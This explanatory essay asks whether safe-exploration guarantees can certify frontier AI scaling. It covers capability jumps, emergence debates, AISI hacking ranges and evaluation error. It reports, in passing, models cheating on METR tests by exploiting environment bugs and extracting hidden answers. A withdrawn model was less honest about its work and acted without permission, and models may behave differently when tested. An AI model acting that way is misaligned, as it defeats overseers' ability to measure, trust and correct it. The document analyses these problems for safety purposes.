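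The most familiar cause is a jump in capability, where one model cannot do something dangerous and a slightly larger one can. A good test would reveal this, but only after the developer had built the larger model. How often this happens is an empirical question.

Harm can also jump while capability rises smoothly. If defenders can fix ten security flaws a week, a model that finds nine a week causes no lasting trouble. A model that finds eleven adds one unfixed flaw every week, or 52 after a year, yet a test that counted flaws would show only a rise from nine to eleven. Smooth capability curves therefore don't show that the guarantee holds, because the theorem requires the *safety* function to be smooth.

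Sometimes the slope changes without a jump. Suppose safety falls by 0.5 per doubling up to 9 and by 3 per doubling after that. The operator's certified step from 8.25 to 9.625 then gives a safety reading of −0.375, the same reading she would have got from a sudden drop of 1.56 at 9. If she had assumed *L* = 3 from the start, she would have approached 9.33 and stayed safe, but no value of *L* helps with a sudden drop.

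Some functions lie between these two. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, borrows a model from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual changes can cause abrupt ones. In this model, an AI system stays in a safe resting state while a control parameter is below a critical value. Above that value, the safe state disappears and the system moves to a different, possibly distant one. Perrier does not specify the parameter but suggests it could be compute, data, the system's agency or the strength of attacks on it.

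In Perrier's main example, the change in the system grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value. Going 0.01 past it might produce a change of 0.1, and going a hundredth as far would still produce a change of 0.01. The curve is continuous, but close to the critical value it is steeper than any Lipschitz constant allows. The paper presents a toy model with no data from real AI systems, and it is inconsistent, because elsewhere it assumes that the system's state grows without limit just past the critical value. Its practical advice is to identify such parameters and keep them away from their critical values, which would be sensible if those values were known, but they aren't.

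A jump can also come from an input that the developer left out of its measure of distance, such as a new scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Suppose a model at *x* = 8 has a safety margin of 2 and someone publishes a scaffold that reduces it by 2.5. The margin is now −0.5, but the admission rule does not reject the model because the measured distance is zero.

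Berkenkamp and colleagues account for outside conditions, such as a robot's battery level or the weather, which they call contexts. The algorithm doesn't choose the context, but it learns how safety varies with it and keeps a separate safe set for each. The theorem assumes that at least one safe setting is already known for every context that arises. Otherwise the algorithm has to stop and get help from an expert. A developer can meet this assumption for its own scaffolds by testing each one before use, but once a model is public, outsiders decide when the next scaffold appears.

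An allowance for change over time, like the one in TVSafeOpt, would solve part of this problem. If a developer thought that new scaffolds could reduce safety by at most 0.5 a month, a model with a lower bound of 1.5 could stay in use for three months before the bound reached zero. The allowance would not cover the scaffold that reduces safety by 2.5 in one month.

### Learning where a threshold is by not crossing it

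If safety can collapse without warning, the operator can learn from her readings how safe the present setting is, but not how safe the settings just beyond it are. At 8.25, which is 0.75 short of the drop, her instrument gives an accurate and fairly comfortable reading, and she learns only that she has not reached the drop yet.

In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) study a decision of this kind. They look for the best climate policy when warming past an unknown threshold would abruptly and irreversibly change how the climate behaves. Their policymaker learns about the threshold by watching how the climate responds in each period. In their simulations, the possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax, increasingly over time, and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. Like the firm in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the policymaker weighs risk against benefit and still allows some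 further warming.

A safe record supports different conclusions about the next step depending on what someone believed beforehand. The table gives the chance that a fourfold step crosses the threshold, at the start and after ten doublings without incident.

| Belief about the threshold | Next fourfold step, at the start | Next fourfold step, after ten safe doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere in the first 20 doublings | 10% | 20% |
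| Constant rate of 0.05 per doubling | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Constant rate, equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.2 | 17.5% | 6.0% |

Ten safe doublings make the next step twice as risky in the first row, leave its risk unchanged in the second, and cut it by two thirds in the third. In the first row, the threshold must lie within a certain range, and each safe step leaves fewer places where it could be. In the third row, a high rate would probably have led to a failure by now, so the low rate becomes more likely. A developer that cites its safe record as a reason to continue is therefore relying on a belief like the one in the third row, and someone who expects a threshold within a certain range could cite the same record as a reason to stop.

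Diekert, who studies shared natural resources, writes that the exact location of a tipping point is almost always unknown, and that this uncertainty may lead people to adopt a safe minimum standard of conservation. On the dial, the equivalent would be to stop at the highest setting already tried. *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold* (Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello, 2014) considers a milder case, a pollutant whose damage people can reverse at some cost. The manager repeatedly chooses a pollution level, and each choice can reveal something about where the threshold is. Whether experimenting is worthwhile depends on the cost of restoration, what is already known about the threshold, and how much the manager discounts the future.

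Most of this literature assumes that crossing the threshold has an immediate effect, so a planner who has seen no catastrophe can be certain that every past step was safe. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, point out that this assumption poorly describes most real situations. Their example is the Greenland ice sheet, which may already have passed the point of dramatic melting without anyone knowing. In their model, crossing the threshold causes a catastrophe after a random delay. They compare the situation to that of a skater on thin ice, who may hear the first crack some time before the ice breaks.

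The legacy of the past is the probability that earlier steps have already triggered the catastrophe. It falls as time passes without incident and rises with each new step, so a recent rapid increase leaves a larger legacy than the same increase long ago. Suppose a fourfold step has a 9.5 percent chance of triggering a catastrophe, which would appear after an exponentially distributed delay averaging one year. If nothing happens, the legacy is 6.0 percent after six months, 3.7 percent after a year and 1.4 percent after two years. If the developer took another such step every six months, the legacy just before each step would climb towards 16 percent. Waiting between steps therefore helps even if the developer runs no new tests, whereas in SafeOpt only a measurement can improve a certificate.

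The best response to a large legacy depends on two levels that Liski and Salanié calculate. The first is where the planner would stop experimenting if the results of each step came at once. The second is where the planner would aim if a catastrophe were certain. If the second level is higher, as when preparation would do little to reduce the damage, a larger legacy makes the planner *less* cautious, because it is better to collect the benefits while they last. If the second level is lower, the planner first pulls back to limit the damage, waits for the legacy to shrink, and later returns to the old level or goes beyond it.

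They illustrate this with a pandemic in which the planner weighs economic activity against deaths, and too many infections at once might overwhelm the hospitals. One planner would let infections rise, while one who puts more weight on lives would lock down early and ease restrictions later. Safe exploration has no counterpart to the first planner's fatalism, because a lower estimate of safety never permits a longer step. A company could use the first planner's reasoning to justify scaling faster if it believed it had already set off a disaster and could no longer do much to reduce the harm.

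## Whether AI capability has in fact jumped

Calculations about jumps in capability matter for frontier scaling only if such jumps happen. Researchers have argued about whether they do since 2022, mostly using everyday skills such as arithmetic, because they had few records of dangerous ones.

Researchers already knew that a language model's average error in predicting text, called cross-entropy loss, falls smoothly as training compute grows. Performance on particular tasks was less predictable. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones, and they listed more than twenty examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then did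 far better at about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations).

The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective, and suggested training a different kind of model of comparable size. But Google later got above-chance results from PaLM, a model of the same general kind as GPT-3, just by using about ten times the compute.

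Techniques can be emergent too. Fine-tuning models to follow written instructions made them worse at new tasks when they had been trained with 7 × 10²¹ operations or fewer, and helped only at around 10²³. A developer that tried the technique only on a small model would have concluded that it was useless. A method for drawing out dangerous abilities might also fail on one model and work on the next.

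The data behind these examples have wide gaps. GPT-3's ability to add four- and five-digit numbers appeared in the largest model, which took about 13 times the compute of the next largest, or 3.8 doublings. Either a sudden jump or a steady improvement between those two models would have produced the same two data points. A developer that tested at every fourfold increase in compute would have had one more model to test between them.

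### Smooth skills and sudden scores

The best-known reply came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that most apparent jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Language models write in small pieces called tokens, and a sum is correct only if every digit is. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of *n* tokens right with probability

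pⁿ

This stays near zero until *p* is high and then climbs quickly. The table also applies to other tasks with many steps. Its last column uses 32 steps, the length of a simulated cyberattack that the UK government uses to test AI models.

| Chance of getting each step right | All 5 steps right | All 32 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 3% |
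| 95% | 77% | 19% |
| 98% | 90% | 52% |
| 99% | 95% | 72% |

Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether apparent jumps in ability come from how it is measured. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement with scale. When they kept the strict scoring but added more questions, even the small models beat chance. A model that solves one problem in 1,000 will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, so a short test can make a weak ability look absent.

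Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that had been claimed there. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only if the model's top choice among several options is correct. By choosing a harsh enough score, the researchers also produced sudden jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps.

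Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that cross-entropy loss was already improving at scales where accuracy was still near chance. But they could not predict from the loss the scale at which accuracy would rise sharply, which a developer planning its next model needs to know.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, says it is still contested whether abilities emerge suddenly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that smoother scores remove some jumps but not all. For example, training runs that differ only in their random seed can end up in two separate groups, presumably those that learned the skill and those that did not. The average over many runs could then rise gradually while each run jumps, so a company that trains one frontier model at a time could still see a sudden jump.

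For safety, the right score depends on how the harm happens. If an attack needs 32 steps in a row, the all-or-nothing score is the one that tracks the harm. In the table, its success rate goes from 3 to 52 percent as the reliability of each step goes from 90 to 98 percent. (Real steps aren't independent and models can retry, so the true numbers would differ.)

This is a steep slope rather than a true jump, so the admission rule can handle it if *L* is large enough. The chance of completing *n* steps can change up to *n* times as fast as the reliability of each step. If reliability rose by at most 2 percentage points per doubling of effective compute, the chance of completing all 32 steps could rise by as much as 64 points per doubling. A developer that looked only at completed attacks would also get little warning. At 90 percent reliability per step, all ten of ten attempts would fail about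 70 percent of the time. The developer could detect the danger earlier by scoring each step separately.

### Google DeepMind's evidence for continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with their inputs, and gives four arguments for this assumption.

Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that large, sudden improvements are rare in fields where many people are working hard on the same goal. The work splits into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one of them either leaves the others as bottlenecks or adds only a little to the total. Grace and colleagues searched for exceptions and found several cases in which some measure of a technology gained more than a century's worth of progress at once. The DeepMind researchers still consider such events rare, but they accept that the history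 of technology might not be a guide after a big enough change in how people build AI.

Owen found in 2024 that scores on large collections of tests, which measure broad ability, can be predicted across a tenfold increase in compute with an error of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted an average over 17 tasks much more accurately, to within one point, from models that used a twentieth of the compute. Ruan and colleagues summarized many models' test scores in a few numbers, and the most important one rose smoothly across a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

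But an error of 20 points is large compared with a typical safety margin. On Anthropic's 2023 test, a model that passed two of the five tasks was only 10 points below the alarm threshold. Errors should be smaller over the fourfold step that Anthropic planned than over a tenfold one, but a test of hacking may not be as predictable as an average over hundreds of ordinary skills.

Scores on individual tasks do jump, but rarely by much. Most reported jumps were 50 points or less. A search of the literature on emergence found only a few tasks on which models went from chance to above 90 percent in one step. GPT-3 did this on MAWPS, a set of math word problems, and GPT-4 did it on Hindsight Neglect, a task its creators intended to trip up language models. In both cases the larger model used roughly ten or more times as much compute as the smaller one, though the GPT-4 figure relies on outside estimates.

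Steps that large between consecutive models are unusual, so these examples mostly show what can happen when a developer leaves a wide gap between tests. They don't give a value for *λ*, the rate of jumps, because that would require dividing the few cases found in a literature search by the number of tasks and scale-ups researchers examined, including the uneventful ones nobody wrote about.

Finally, some people expect future models to cross a threshold beyond which they can reason coherently enough to gain many abilities at once. Google DeepMind finds this the most convincing case for a coming jump, but responds with the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Performance with this method improves smoothly in aggregate as scale increases, and the apparent threshold is the scale at which it starts to beat direct answers.

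The researchers are less sure about two parts of their case. First, people usually find a smooth measure only after a natural one has jumped, so pointing to the smooth one may be hindsight. Users care whether a program works, and it is unclear whether anyone could predict that from a smoother measure. Second, many academic studies vary the size of the model but keep the scaffold fixed. Developers improve both, so the jumps they see could be larger.

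### Broad progress since 2024

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* provides a way to test the claim about broad ability on newer models. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that a model with capability *C* scores

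σ(α(C − D))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*. Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and *α* sets how steep it is. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a low *α*, and scores on it rise gradually. If all of its tasks are about equally hard, *α* is high, and models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything within a short range.

The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year on this scale. At that pace, going from 5 to 95 percent on a benchmark would take 2.7 years if its *α* is 4 and a little over three months if its *α* is 40. A single hard task is an extreme case because it has no spread of difficulty. Steady general progress can therefore produce sudden jumps in scores on individual tests.

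Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The formula includes neither dates nor compute, so the data could have shown jumps against either. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with its own fixed recipe, doubling compute added about 0.12 units on average. This is probably the closest available measurement of how general ability rises with compute. At that rate, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with no improvement in algorithms would take about nine doublings. The slope differed between the families, and the estimate is thirteen doublings with the lowest slope and eight with the highest.

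Measured against time, AI progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that capability grew 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. They attribute faster progress from late 2024 to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their method for detecting accelerations isn't very reliable, since it reported them in 38 percent of simulations that contained none. But METR's measurements of software tasks show a similar change in 2024.

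Epoch estimates that the index has climbed steadily since then, by about 14 to 15 points a year. The 2026 scores show no break from this trend. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 162. At the usual pace, four points is three to four months of progress.

A different index shows a similar result for the next model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra and ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The leading models still fall short of expert workers in some respects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard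 Epoch expects of its employees.

These results support Google DeepMind's claim that general ability tends not to jump. But a single score can hide differences between skills. On Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where it trailed an Anthropic model. Epoch also does not design its index to measure the dangers that a certificate has to cover.

### Hacking tests in 2026

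The best public record of a dangerous ability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before release. It estimates how long tasks would take a human expert, then finds the longest ones that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, completed tasks that take an expert 16 minutes at that rate.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded both" trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

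AISI also could not tell by how much the two models had exceeded the trends. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate the length of task they could complete. The trend before these two models was fairly solid, since leaving out any one model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

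AISI also runs longer simulated attacks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a small corporate network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete it. A later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10, that checkpoint also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

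If the 32 steps were independent, success in 3 of 10 attempts would require each step to work about 96 percent of the time, and success in 6 of 10 would require about 98 percent. A small difference in the reliability of each step can therefore produce a visible difference between two models, though with only ten attempts each, some of that difference may be luck. The results also show that a developer can increase capability somewhat by continuing to train, without releasing anything.

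AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December it announced that two had. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra solved all 12 of its attempts, so its true success rate is above about 78 percent with 95 percent confidence.

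The models worked without human help. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. A typical run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

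The test had some important limits:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with attacks.
- No human defenders watched the network, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today.

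These limits are good reasons not to conclude that the models can break into any well-defended company, and the National Cyber Security Centre also cautions against that conclusion. But GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network, so a weakness in it does not by itself explain why that model failed. The results may also understate what the models can do, since AISI considers them "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

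The Zero Energy task is the clearest recent challenge to Google DeepMind's condition that sudden improvements must not be too large. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed it and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded, although the two models are four points apart on Epoch's index. GPT-5.6 Sol may have come close, though. The goal was to recover one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, so a model that got most of the way would still have failed.

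Google DeepMind's argument that a model's other weaknesses will limit the effects of a narrow jump in capability is less reassuring here, because Zero Energy was already a long task that combined research, planning and tool-building. Most of the remaining obstacles were outside the model, namely human defenders and the safeguards that AISI had removed.

Sudden results on hard tests are partly a product of test design. AISI builds each range to be beyond current models, so the score goes from zero to something high when the frontier passes it. A record of such tests will contain many jumps even if ability rises smoothly. Test design less easily explains the failed prediction. AISI had better access to these models than almost any other outsider, and it still misjudged how soon one would solve its range. The admission rule requires a developer to put an upper limit on how much worse the next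 model could be, and this forecast would have been a poor basis for that limit.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 uses abstract puzzle environments to measure how efficiently an AI system learns something new. When the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, it found that the best model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. This is a very fast rise in six months, though the July score suggests a steep climb rather than a single jump.

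On the day of the 62.7 percent score, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same benchmark. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the higher score came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The lower score came from a standard harness that works the same way for every developer's models. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter, which is unavailable to OpenAI's rivals and includes features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works.

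The two scores differ by 37 points, although the model's training compute was the same for both. The previous section gave an invented example of a new scaffold removing a model's safety margin. This is a real case of the same effect, but with a harmless skill instead of a dangerous one. It also complicates the comparison over time, because developers might have raised the March models' scores too by tuning a harness for them. Some of the rise could therefore reflect how much of each model's ability the standard harness fails to elicit.

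ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra's result a "meaningful step change" in solving new environments and in learning them efficiently. The foundation stressed that its puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world, and that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

### Jumps against time and jumps against inputs

All the 2026 results above either measure progress over time or compare one model with another. Safe exploration and Google DeepMind's assumption both require results measured against inputs, such as training compute. Outsiders cannot make that comparison, because no estimates of training compute appear to have been published for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview.

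Whether the acceleration in hacking ability calls for a larger *L* depends on how fast effective compute was growing. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for task length fell from 8 months to 4.7, so progress became 1.7 times as fast. If effective compute grew ninefold a year throughout, as in Anthropic's illustrative baseline, task length went from doubling every 2.1 doublings of effective compute to every 1.2, and a developer would need a larger *L* for hacking. If effective compute also started growing 1.7 times as fast, task length still grew by the same amount per doubling of effective compute, so the old *L* would still be right and the developer would only have to test more often.

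Even if companies published their training compute, this would settle only part of the question, because algorithms also improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability about sixfold a year, but their estimates for three Llama families range from a factor of 1 (no reduction) to 50. A year of algorithmic progress could therefore have the same effect as anywhere from zero to 5.6 doublings of training compute.

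Research effort is even harder to measure now that AI does some of the research. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. If models like this speed up research inside the company, only the company can see by how much. That makes it hard for outsiders to refute the claim that progress is continuous, because its defenders can always attribute a sudden gain to a hidden increase in research.

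Prices are weak evidence about the jump on Zero Energy. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI charges four times as much for GPT-6.2 Astra as for GPT-6.2 Sol. If the Astra models are much larger than the Sol models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may be several doublings apart, even though OpenAI released both in 2026. But companies set prices for many reasons, and GPT-6.2 Sol performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index at roughly 15 percent of the cost per task.

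OpenAI could largely answer the question by publishing the ratio between the two models' effective compute. If the ratio was fortyfold, the change from no successes to all successes took up to 5.3 doublings, and a developer testing at every fourfold increase would have had two intermediate models in which to look for early signs of it. If the ratio was fourfold, the whole change happened within a single testing interval of the size Anthropic used to consider short enough.

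## Whether safety can be measured at each step

Testing at every doubling of effective compute protects a developer only if the tests measure safety accurately. The operator of the dial knew her instrument was accurate to within 0.5. Safe exploration algorithms need a similar known limit on measurement error, which evaluations of AI models often don't provide.

### What the algorithms assume about a reading

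In the setting that Amani and colleagues describe, the learner gets a noisy reading of the safety function itself in every round:

y = g(x) + ε

The measurement error *ε* may be random, but the theorems restrict how. *Benefits of Monotonicity* gives the usual condition, which has to hold for every real number *λ*:

E[exp(λεₜ) | past] ≤ exp(λ²R²/2)

The left side is an average over the possible errors in round *t*, given everything that happened in earlier rounds and the setting now being measured. *R* is the size of the noise. The condition, as stated in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022), makes extreme errors rare and forces the average error to be zero. Suppose every reading were 1 too high and *R* were 0.5. At *λ* = 1 the left side would be 2.72 and the right side 1.13, so the condition would fail. Raising *R* to 1.5 would satisfy the inequality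 at *λ* = 1, but at *λ* = 0.1 the left side would still be larger, at 1.105 against 1.011.

The user also has to know the size of the noise, because the confidence factor Sui and colleagues use in StageOpt depends on it. With the other inputs as before, tripling the noise size from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the factor from 3.1 to 7.4. A user who assumed 0.5 when the true size was 1.5 would get intervals less than half as wide as they should be.

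*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* derives confidence intervals for more general kinds of noise. But analyzing the readings alone cannot reveal an error that is the same in all of them.

### A test that overstates the margin

Suppose the operator's instrument reads 1 too high at every setting, while she still believes that it is accurate to within 0.5.

| Setting tried | True safety | Reading | Lower bound | Farthest setting certified |
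|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 6.5 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 9.75 |
| 9.75 | 1.13 | 2.13 | 1.63 | 11.38 |
| 11.38 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.81 | 12.19 |
| 12.19 | −0.09 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 12.59 |

Her fourth step takes her past the edge at 12, but her lower bound there is still well above zero, so she continues towards 13. Her data look normal because a constant error cancels out when she subtracts one reading from another, so the readings fall by 0.5 per unit, just as true safety does. When safety dropped suddenly at 9, she could at least see from the next reading that she had crossed the threshold, but here she can't. In the scaling version of the example, each extra unit of overstatement moves the stopping point by two doublings.

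Taking more readings makes this problem worse, because SafeOpt would narrow its interval around the wrong value. If readings are 1 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of only 0.05 but is still about 1 too high.

She might catch a constant error at the seed if she had another way of knowing how safe the seed was. An error that grows is harder to catch. If the error starts at zero and rises by 0.1 for each unit of the dial, her first reading is exactly right, but her path runs 0, 5.5, 8.8, 10.78, 11.97, 12.68, and the fifth step is unsafe. If the error grew by 0.5 per unit, every reading would be 6 and she would never have a reason to stop.

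Errors in the other direction only cost reach. Readings that are 1 too low would stop her near 9 instead of 11.

### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A test overstates the safety margin whenever it understates what the model can do. This can happen when testers use poor prompts or weak tools, or give the model too little time. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much such choices can matter. A test team also has limited staff and time, whereas a released model has a very large number of users, who try things the team never thought of.

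OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using a model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The paper explains that the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. This is plausible, since a model that takes an unwanted action once in 1,000 actions has about a 5 percent chance of taking one during a 50-action test, but a 99 percent chance during a 5,000-action working session.

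OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. It took the episode as support for iterative deployment, which is fair, since limited use did reveal the problem. In safe exploration terms, though, the company discovered that its safety measurement was wrong by trying a setting that had been measured as safe.

Some abilities are hard to test. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks, some of which call for judgement. Models had to design AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered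 useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results look much better in coding and mathematics, partly because a computer can check the answers, which makes these skills easier to train and test.

Outside testers are also limited to measuring the models they are given. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, discusses METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to about 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

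Tests may also be biased in the opposite direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, because they favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark. He cites OpenAI's data on its own internal work, in which the length of task its models could handle at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If the same held for dangerous abilities, developers would have a larger safety margin than their tests show and would be stopping too early.

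Naam may well be right about everyday research work, but such work is a poor guide to misuse, because an attacker can pick tasks that suit the model, retry the failures and keep only the successes. The two biases don't cancel out, because they can affect different skills. A benchmark suite could overstate how well a model manages a messy project and understate how well it finds security flaws.

### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

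METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release are an example of a measurement that stopped working. METR was trying to find the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. It counts a model as cheating when the model tries to exploit bugs in the test environment or use a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

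| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Newsroom America puts the doubling time of METR's original trend at four months. At that pace, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates is about 18 months of progress.

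Whether a cheating attempt should count as a failure or a success depends on whether the model could have solved the task honestly, which probably varies from task to task. In tests of hacking ability, the standard method scores the attempt as zero, even though finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is some evidence of the ability that worries the developer.

METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range, which fits this judgement. But relying on a trend means assuming smoothness. The operator of the dial uses *L* to justify a step and then takes a reading to check where she has landed. METR had no usable reading of its own, so it had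 to use the trend for the check as well, and only OpenAI's scores could have revealed a break from that trend.

An earlier evaluation went more smoothly. METR had judged that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves outside human control. When OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, which was on trend. This resembles a certified step, since METR judged the next model from the last one and then took a measurement to confirm that judgement. Even so, the estimate had a nearly fivefold uncertainty range, from 75 to 350 minutes.

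### Ability as a stand-in for safety

Even a perfect test of ability would not measure *g*. The spinal cord patient could report that a pattern hurt, so the researchers measured something close to the harm itself. An AI developer can't collect data on catastrophes by causing them, so it measures what a model can do and infers the model's safety from that, the strength of its safeguards, and how it tends to behave.

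Each of these adds its own error. Suppose the safety margin is the strength of the safeguards minus the model's capability. If the developer can measure each to within 0.5, it knows the margin only to within 1. On the dial, the furthest point it could approach would fall from 11 to 10, even if neither measurement were biased.

Behaviour can also get worse while ability improves, and a test of ability alone would not show this. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that, compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

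The episode is good evidence that developers can measure some of what matters and act on it. It was also a fairly easy case, because the model's faults would have annoyed customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. A fault that appeared only in rare, high-stakes situations would be harder to find and more expensive to act on.

METR focused on capabilities in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol because it thinks current models' limited capabilities do more than their alignment to prevent catastrophic loss of control. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve. Developers will then rely more on behavioural tests, and a model can behave differently when it recognises a test.

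### Models that can influence their own readings

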